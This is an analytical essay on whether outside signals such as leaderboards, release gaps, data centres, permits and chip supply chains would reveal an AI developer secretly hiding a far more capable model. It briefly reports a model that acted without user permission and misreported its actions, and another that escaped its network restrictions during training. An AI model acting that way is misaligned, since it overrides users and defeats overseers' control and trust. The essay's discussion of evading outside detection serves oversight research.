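# Which Outside Signals of AI Capability Would Survive Deliberate Concealment by Developers

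## What a hidden model would be, and how to judge a signal

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, rivals, investors and researchers cannot directly measure what the newest systems can do, so they infer it, mostly from traces the developers leave, such as leaderboard scores, product launches, data centres under construction, staff remarks, resignations and investment terms. Many of these traces exist because developers show their work to attract customers, recruits and capital.

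That habit could end, and a developer might train a model far better than anything on the market, keep it for its own use and say nothing about it. Only some of the usual traces would remain, and only some of those would help an outsider tell a company with a secret model from one going about ordinary business.

### Internal deployment and the internal-public gap

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* distinguishes it from limited external deployment, in which a few chosen partners get access, and from public deployment.

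A model can do harm or good without going on sale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the main dangers in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Thieves could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), employees could misuse the model, and an AI agent working on company systems could pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR also objected to developers building models in secret and announcing them only at release. Because this secrecy is normal commercial practice, silence before a launch doesn't prove bad intent.

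The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. Every developer has some gap, because training and testing come before launch. Outsiders got unusually good data on one such gap in April 2026, when Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. R&D World compared these results with the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, and of two rivals' public models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

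| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Better of the two rivals | Lead over Opus 4.6 | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (competition mathematics) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 55.3 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 56.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
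| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

In competition mathematics, Anthropic's own gap was enormous, but anyone could buy nearly the same ability from OpenAI. In software engineering, Anthropic's model also led those of every other developer. The GPQA scores are close partly because all the models are near the top of the scale, where the test no longer distinguishes between them. All these figures are a developer's reports about its own product, so their reliability depends on the quality of its testing.

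A hidden model is one that is far ahead of anything public and whose developer conceals its existence or ability. There is no agreed threshold for "far ahead", but a lead like the one on SWE-bench Pro, across most kinds of work, would be a reasonable threshold. A company's unreleased model doesn't qualify, even if it is far ahead of the company's public one, if a competitor already sells a model that is just as good.

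### Withholding, silence and deception

Concealment comes in three degrees. The first is withholding, where a developer doesn't release a model but says so, which gives outsiders a claim to check. The second is silence, where the developer says nothing. Outsiders then have no claim to check, though according to an argument economists call unravelling, silence can itself reveal the secret. The third is deception, where the developer gives outsiders a misleading claim by saying or staging something false, such as denying that a model exists or passing off a weaker one as its best.

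Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented case of a developer withholding a model, and at first Anthropic did not disclose that it existed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that some outside partners had the model for several weeks before the public announcement. According to SecurityWeek, the magazine Fortune reported on the model less than two weeks before that announcement, so at least four weeks after internal use began.

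On 7 April Anthropic broke its silence about Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It named eleven outside organisations that would use the model to find and fix security flaws, and extended access to more than 40 others. The system card was the first that the company had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. According to a footnote in the card, the decision did not follow from any requirement in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore withheld the model by choice, which matters for judging its motives, and it also chose to explain the decision.

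Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic had opened Claude Fable 5 to the public, only fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos began. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, but it passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written some four months after the February start, still counted Mythos as unreleased. Both descriptions are defensible, because a company can give the public its internal capability for office work while withholding it for hacking. Outsiders who ask only whether a model "is out" will miss that difference.

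GPT-6.1 Astra fails both halves of the definition of a hidden model, because OpenAI did not hide the model or the decision to shelve it, and the reason it gave was the model's bad conduct, with no claim of a great leap in ability. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it fell short in tests of whether it follows human intent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Jain also told the Journal the model had improved in other respects. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New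 Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Mint describes a less clear-cut case, another OpenAI system. This internal research model got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later and said that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders learned that another model existed and what it did in one incident, but little about how capable it was. A developer can thus disclose that a model exists without revealing its ability. This may be common, since Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed an Axios report in November 2026 that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than their public ones.

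Writers differ on what counts as a hidden model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, applies the term to internal models in general. Its leading example from 2025 is an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and which the company did not plan to release for months. Because that result was publicly known, the model should be classed as withheld rather than hidden, a distinction that matters a great deal for detection.

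None of these cases involved full concealment, but that is weak reassurance because a list of known cases can include only models that somebody disclosed or discovered.

### Why a developer would hide a model, and why it would not

The main motive cited for secrecy is competition with rivals. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, its owner may gain more by using it to build the next model than by renting it out. Release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train their systems on its outputs (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since Axios reports that Fable 5 hands some requests connected with distillation to a weaker model. Even announcing a model without releasing it could hurt the leading developer by prompting rivals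 to spend more.

A second reason to keep a model secret is to reduce the risk of theft, since spies and criminals look harder where they know there is something to steal. METR argues for openness but concedes in a note that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives "some degree of security through obscurity".

Governments could also push a developer towards secrecy, in two opposite ways. Officials who see military value in a model may want it kept from other states. The US government has shown that it will intervene in releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites its export controls on Claude Fable and its restriction of GPT-5.6. Alternatively, the developer may fear its own government and hide a model to avoid regulation, a forced halt or nationalisation. Disclosure does attract official attention. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s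 Spud Next?*, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve had reportedly warned large banks about Mythos within about a week of its announcement. The two cases differ in who knows about the model. When the state backs the secret, some officials already know, so a trace that only officials can see does not protect anyone else.

But developers also have commercial reasons not to conceal their best models. Axios reports that Fable 5 is priced at double Anthropic's Opus models, and a model kept internal brings in no such sales revenue. Concealment also makes hiring and fundraising harder. Good researchers like to join a company whose success they can see. Bloomberg reported that in November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from listing its shares. Investors at those prices want evidence of growth, and a developer that hides its best model has to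 persuade them with weaker ones.

How these forces balance depends on whether a lead in AI lasts, which nobody has settled. If competitors match each advance within months and cheap models do most of what expensive ones do, a company that hides its model loses revenue and gains very little. If the model's own research widens the company's lead, secrecy could be worth almost any amount of lost sales. The arguments against hiding also weaken as the model improves, because a company whose AI does the work of researchers has less need to recruit them and can keep earning money from its old model. Companies' openness today is therefore a poor guide to how they will act once their AI can do that work.

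### A reference scenario

Traces are easier to compare against one fixed case. The case here is a hypothetical developer with 3,000 staff and computing power of 1 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent equals one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). It keeps selling its old model and releases nothing new, while secretly using a far more capable model internally. With supporting equipment, each H100-equivalent draws roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts, so the whole stock needs roughly 1 to 1.3 gigawatts at full load.

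The figures are invented, and the leading developers' conduct in late 2026 does not match what they describe. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two newer models in the same week that it wrote about its decision to postpone GPT-6.1 Astra.

The million chips are the developer's capacity, or the computing power it holds. Its capability is what its models can do. An outsider might estimate capacity to within a few tens of per cent and still know nothing about capability, since two companies with the same chips can get very different results from them.

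The scenario therefore needs a comparison case, a second developer with the same chips, staff numbers and ageing product that has released nothing new because its latest training run disappointed. A trace is useful to the extent that it distinguishes the two companies. Many striking facts about the developer with the hidden model would be equally true of the other.

### Testing a trace

Whether a trace would survive deliberate suppression depends first on who produces it and who else holds a record of it. A developer can keep a model off a leaderboard, but it cannot use electricity without a power station generating it. Utilities, landlords, suppliers and lenders also keep their own books, and they have their own reasons to keep them accurate even if the developer wants secrecy.

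The next criterion is how much a developer would have to give up to suppress a trace. A developer that stays off a leaderboard loses some publicity, but one that left a billion dollars' worth of chips idle to use less power would defeat the purpose of having the hidden model. A trace is hard to suppress when doing so means giving up the activity that produces it. The last criterion is timing, because a trace may survive and still arrive too late. Fortune's report on Mythos came out at least four weeks into the model's internal use. If the worry is a model that transforms its owner's research within a few months, a four-week delay is tolerable, but an annual filing is close to useless.

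Observers must also decide whether to believe a signal that survives. An older literature examines how states judge one another's strength when each has reason to mislead. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence into signals and indices. For Jervis, a signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note or a promise. An honest sender and a liar can both issue one, so its credibility depends entirely on the sender's reputation. An index is a statement or act that observers believe is tied to the sender's real ability or intentions and is therefore hard to fake.

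The Mythos announcement contained both signals and indices. A benchmark score in a system card is a signal in Jervis's sense, since readers who accept it are trusting Anthropic to report honestly. The software flaws were closer to indices. Anthropic described a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The software's maintainers could examine the flaw and had already patched it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a text that the company could later use to prove it had known the details that day. Anthropic could not have faked a real flaw, but it could in principle have paid human experts to find one, so the flaws are strong but imperfect evidence of the model's ability.

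Jervis's definition depends on what observers *believe*. Once an actor learns which indices its observers rely on, it has a reason to manipulate them, and Jervis spent much of the book on this consequence. An index is also always an index of something in particular. A large data centre is very hard to fake and is excellent evidence of capacity, but it is not evidence of a secret model, because the unlucky twin also has a large data centre.

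Probability theory makes that last point exact. The likelihood ratio of a signal (in the everyday sense of the word, which covers indices too) is how probable the signal is if there is a hidden model, divided by how probable it is if there is none. Bayes' rule then says how far the signal should move an observer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An observer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has a hidden model has prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

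Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with a hidden model has a 95% chance of opening a new data centre this year, and that a developer without a hidden model has a 90% chance, because nearly all developers are building them. If the data centre opens, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the observer's 5% suspicion rises to about 5.3%. A new data centre is visible from space and practically impossible to conceal, yet it provides little evidence of a hidden model.

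If no data centre had opened in the same example, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.10, or one half, and the suspicion would have fallen to about 2.6%. When nearly everyone produces a trace, its absence is more informative than its presence, which provides almost no information.

Other traces are rare whether or not the model exists, such as an apparent internal company document describing it. If such a document has a 20% chance of surfacing when the model exists and a 1% chance, through forgery or misunderstanding, when it does not, the ratio is 20, and seeing one raises a 5% suspicion to about 51%. But a secretive developer works to prevent such leaks. If its precautions cut the 20% to 2%, the ratio falls to 2, and a document that surfaces raises the suspicion only to about 9.5%, because error or forgery is now a much more plausible explanation. Concealment lowers the ratio by reducing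 its numerator, and misdirection can also lower it by making false alarms more common, which raises the denominator.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is easier to estimate than the numerator, because there are years of records of how developers build, hire, publish and postpone when, as far as anyone knows, they are hiding nothing of consequence. There is no confirmed case of a hidden model, so the numerator has to be estimated by reasoning about what a secretive developer would want to do and be able to do. Any likelihood ratio for a hidden model is therefore partly conjecture, and an estimate to two decimal places is suspiciously precise.

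The denominator deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a release can be missing for many ordinary reasons. A model that fails to appear on schedule may have failed its safety tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, a government may have restricted it, or the company may be short of chips. R&D World thought that scarce computing power had probably helped keep Mythos Preview off general sale, and noted that OpenAI had shut down its video product Sora in March 2026 in part to free processors for other work. Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for the same shortage, or simply marketing. Each of these explanations makes a missing release more likely even when there is no hidden model, so a missing release is weaker evidence that a hidden model exists.

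## Leaderboards, apps and release schedules

Much of what outsiders learn about a model before its launch comes from the developer's preparations to sell it. Staff test the model on the public, add its name to the app, connect it to the paid service and publish test results, and most of this happens at least partly in public view. A developer that isn't planning a launch can skip all of these steps and lose almost nothing.

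### Traces of a coming launch

Visitors to the leaderboard Arena compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the group that ran it in 2024, let developers enter unreleased models anonymously, under a policy that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted. These entries give developers the public's opinion before launch, but they also hint to watchers that a launch is near. TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* inferred an approaching launch from a set of unreleased Google models.

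An anonymous leaderboard entry can still be traced to its developer. *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) describes how an error message about too many requests revealed that OpenAI was behind an unattributed Arena entry. This leak was possible only because OpenAI had connected the model to a public website. A developer can compare a hidden model with its rivals' models in private by buying access to them.

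Even a public release may not reveal who built a model. On 20 August 2026, somebody began offering a strong coding model called Ox Alpha for free through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Three days later, no company had admitted to building it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

Names of unreleased models turn up in app code because companies often ship the code for a feature before they switch it on, and hobbyists take the code apart. A model that customers will never be offered needs no menu entry, so its name doesn't have to appear in the code. The name could still slip in by accident if staff use the same app as customers, with extra options.

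Endpoints are the addresses where customers' software sends requests, and developers announce new ones in release notes. A model can be in internal use without appearing in those notes, as Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro shows. Google wrote on 19 May 2026 that the model was already in internal use and would roll out the next month. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* reported that the release notes still had no entry for it after that date had passed.

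Tests on live users disappear for the same reason. Developers turn on a new model for some accounts to catch faults before everyone gets it, and they don't need that check for a model that will never have customers.

Developers can choose not to publish benchmark submissions or system cards, though both sometimes appear without a release. The research organisation Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as "Unreleased", and the Claude Mythos Preview system card is another example. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely. In both cases the developer withheld the system but wanted people to know what it had, whereas a developer trying to conceal a system would publish neither a benchmark submission nor a system card.

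### How a rumour forms

Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how such traces became news in August 2026. An anonymous leaker called "leo" posts a finding on X. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000 followers, repeats it, and then a writer, investor or chief executive adds a theory that readers can hardly tell apart from the finding.

Two claims about Anthropic circulated within about a day of each other that month. One was that the company was testing a successor to Claude Fable 5, probably Fable 5.1, on some users' accounts. In the other, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3.

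Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), so the leakers had been right. Patel's theory is the one that matters for a hidden model, and no customer could check it, because a model that only trains other models never reaches a customer's account. The leakers' good record on launches is therefore little evidence of their reliability on models that nobody plans to launch. If a developer stopped launching models, the leakers would still have an audience but only theories to offer it.

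### Late flagships and improving products

A missing release is much harder to cover up, since outsiders notice it just by waiting. They can compare the delay with the developer's past release schedule or with its rivals' progress. If every developer stalls at once, they probably share a cause, such as a shortage of chips. If one developer falls behind while holding as many chips as the others, it has either failed or held something back, like the two companies in the reference scenario. A secretive developer could also make the gap less obvious by issuing small updates on schedule.

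Improvements in a developer's existing products might instead reveal a hidden model. A large model can write training material for a small one or grade its answers, and the small one gains some of the ability while staying cheap to run. This is distillation again, but within one company. A hidden model that writes good code could also help engineers make the existing service faster. Customers would then see a product getting better, cheaper or faster with no new flagship model to explain it.

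Observers would also see prices fall quickly in an ordinary year. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that technical progress was cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. He also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months after GPT-4's release, at about a tenth of the price, which is a drop of more than sixfold a year. Observers could detect a hidden model's contribution from prices only if it were larger than the difference between those two rates.

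Prices are also a poor measure of costs. A company can sell below cost to win customers, or keep its price up when its costs fall. Faster replies may only mean new chips or fewer users. A developer whose big training run has just failed has good reason to have its engineers improve the old model, so it may well show more of this sign than a developer that is concealing its progress.

### Claude 3.5 Opus and GPT-5

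Outsiders have already tried to infer hidden models from missing releases. In late 2024, two expected flagship models were still unreleased, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of its generation. Anthropic had removed the wording about Opus from its website. In a Bloomberg report excerpted by Willison (2024), a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. Amodei said the company still planned to release Opus but gave no date.

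In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues claimed in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Understanding AI quoted the passage in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Patel has a similar theory about Mythos 2.

In January 2025 the writer Alberto Romero extended the idea to OpenAI, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*. He argued that OpenAI could afford to train an enormous model but not to run it for 300 million people, so it would do better to keep the model internal and use it to teach smaller models that it could sell. Withholding GPT-5 would also spare the company a disappointing launch and postpone an awkward contractual question, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover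 a system that OpenAI's board declared to be artificial general intelligence. Romero thought OpenAI might have used a hidden teacher model to get from o1 to the stronger o3 in barely three months. He called all this speculation, though he considered it likely that GPT-5 was working internally and plausible that OpenAI would never release it.

One of his readers objected that a company could sell the big model at a high price and let customers decide whether it was worth the money. OpenAI soon did roughly that when it released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, in February 2025. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* puts its price at 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. The model was a letdown. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, "a big disaster"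 from the company's point of view.

GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025, and it wasn't the huge model Romero had imagined. Its final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved through later training that rewards good answers. If that is right, the jump from o1 to o3 can be explained without a hidden GPT-5. Both accounts come from outsiders, and neither rules out a larger model that OpenAI never sold.

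The Anthropic half of the story is less settled. Claude 3.5 Opus never came out, and the next Opus model was Opus 4, in May 2025. Amodei denied that a larger model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated this as a rejection of the Opus rumour. But he said the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, which means early 2024. That fits the original 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Romero was writing about the upgraded version released that autumn, so the denial may not cover it. Amodei did say in the same essay that developers sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one try, which would be enough to explain the missing Opus.

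Romero was right about one important thing. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive told reporters, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", and blamed a lack of capacity. Altman was arguing at the time for spending trillions of dollars on data centres, so the claim suited him. If the claim is true, OpenAI's internal models were better than its public ones and the company said so openly, but the claim doesn't show by how much.

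Romero took the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of secret success, but a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) in February took it as a sign that simply making models bigger had stopped working. GPT-4.5's weak performance suggests that the critic was closer to the truth about that generation. GPT-5's absence was decent evidence that OpenAI had something unreleased, but very poor evidence of how good it was.

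### The missing Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google looked even more like it was hiding a model. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date. In July it appeared on Arena and vanished within 30 minutes, according to a user's screenshot described in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Later that month, Google said the model was in testing, as Axios reported in *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026).

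Meanwhile, Google released four small Flash models in 106 days, by the count in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash came out about three weeks after 3.6 Flash, with better coding and an introductory price half its predecessor's launch price, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). At Amodei's ordinary rate, that price cut should have taken six months. An observer in mid-August could have pointed to an acknowledged internal flagship, a brief public glimpse of it, and cheap models improving surprisingly fast, as they would if distilled from a hidden teacher.

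Press reports attributed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro to weakness, not concealment. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026) cited Bloomberg's sources, who said that Google was struggling to fix the model's coding. Current and former employees also blamed layers of management and overlapping coding projects, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*. A developer hiding a strong model might welcome such stories, or even plant them, so they shouldn't be the only evidence used to explain a delay.

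Google's later conduct is better evidence. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google overhauled its DeepMind laboratory, gave up on releasing 3.5 Pro and on 30 September announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it described as comparable to rivals' frontier models. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Artificial Analysis scored Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its combined index. So before the announcement Google probably had a model well ahead of anything it sold, but OpenAI was already selling one about as good, so Argon was not a hidden model.

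Release gaps with ordinary causes closed quickly in 2026. Argon arrived about three months after the June deadline that 3.5 Pro missed, and OpenAI was selling a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of shelving that model. The length of a gap is therefore better evidence of concealment than the fact that one occurred.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with a hidden model has a 95% chance of leaving a three-month gap and an ordinary developer has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so the gap raises a 5% suspicion to about 14%. If only 5% of ordinary developers would leave an 18-month gap while their rivals kept improving, the ratio for that gap is 19 and the suspicion rises to 50%, but by then the developer would have had any hidden model to itself for a year and a half.

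## Buildings, power and chips, and what they are used for

A developer can skip a product launch, but it can't run a large model without chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. These physical signs are therefore far harder to conceal than leaderboard entries or release notes, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing.

### How a large data centre becomes visible

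Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and thousands of chips together need heavy machinery to remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its public catalogue of AI data centres, lists three features that distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite pictures. One is the cooling equipment, rectangular units with fans on top that stand beside the building or on its roof. The others are rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation, the yard of transformers that connects the site to the electricity grid.

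Epoch's researchers also use the fans to estimate roughly how large a site is. They count the cooling units, estimate from the fans how much heat each unit can remove, and work back to the power that the computers inside could use. They then estimate the number of chips, using what they know about which chips the owner buys. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

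Electrical power is an imperfect guide to computing power, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has about a quarter more electrical power for its computers than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less computing power.

Researchers can sometimes tell that a finished site is also running. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam as clear evidence that two of Google's buildings were in operation. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is fast for construction, but outsiders still get many months' notice of new capacity because even free, low-resolution images show the land being cleared.

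The weak point is knowing where to look. Epoch's team usually hears about a site from a company announcement, a newspaper or social media, then looks for it in overhead images. For example, after the New York Times alerted the team to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched pictures of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. A search that starts from published news will tend to miss sites nobody has written about.

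### Records that the developer does not control

Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which many local governments publish online. The permits can list the number of generators, the power of each, the address and the owner. Data-centre builders also disclose details. For example, an impact report by Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene. The grid operator MISO reported large new sources of demand in its region, many of them data centres.

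The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nvidia and the other sellers report their revenue, so analysts can estimate how many chips exist. To hide a large purchase, a developer would need its suppliers to keep it secret, even though they have their own shareholders and auditors to report to.

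Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use, so their cloud providers have their own records of how many chips each developer uses. Google and Meta own most of what their AI laboratories need, so they can keep the equivalent records internal.

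Cloud companies' rental records would survive a developer's attempt at secrecy, but most outsiders couldn't read them. Epoch AI notes that the rental arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. An official who can demand documents from a cloud company could learn more, and much faster, than a researcher studying images of data centre roofs.

### The search for secret sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compiled other people's measurements to assess whether the enforcers of an international AI treaty could find data centres that a country or company had hidden. By July 2026, when they published, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But the sites researchers had located and catalogued held only 15% of the chips.

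In the ownership count, "traced" means estimated with a statistical model, not tracked by serial number. The model, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, starts from sellers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts a chip when the seller books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. It also assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so it can't show which developer is using it.

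The 4.5 million untraced chips are not all missing. Koopmanschap and Barten assign 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that the most important group in this mixture is probably the smaller AI cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Most of these companies are too small to have their own line in the table.

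The 15% figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its catalogue. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the first edition covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Epoch had started with big, well-documented sites, so the other 85% was missing mostly because Epoch hadn't catalogued it yet. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power a company could hide.

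Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI estimated it at 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites in September 2026, and at 46% on 3 December. By the end of November it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computers. The 46% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and Epoch warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

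Smaller data centres are harder to recognise from outside, and there are more of them to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of some 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment that is very unusual on a building that small. A thousand need only the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

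Koopmanschap and Barten take their main test of satellite detection from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to pick out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This fits the argument about cooling, but four misses are too few to set a precise threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. The hit rate also doesn't measure how often the program would mistake an ordinary factory for a data centre, which matters a great deal when scanning a whole country.

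These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that researchers could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. They also describe active concealment as under-investigated, so their range is an informed but untested judgement.

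### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested the method on two sites. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, to open by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite pictures taken five months before the announcement already showed fenced construction yards on the land. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete and gave December 2026 as the completion date for its first phase. But a picture from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation's author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

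The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI, a developer that SpaceX has since acquired. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. The Federation's author also estimated the capacity of one of the site's substations at about 150 megawatts, because it was about the same size as another that the local utility had given that rating. The utility's announcements confirmed the estimate. Epoch's method of counting cooling equipment was less precise and gave 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

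So outsiders with fairly cheap images caught one company exaggerating and another exceeding its permits, which is good evidence that false physical claims about a data centre are hard to sustain. Ordinary satellite imagery can't show chips or what they compute, and it works better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site hardly changes in appearance. Heat-sensing satellites may help with tracking operation. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can resolve details about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to show whether buildings and cooling units are warm, but it can't show the chips or what they compute either.

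### Known buildings, unknown work

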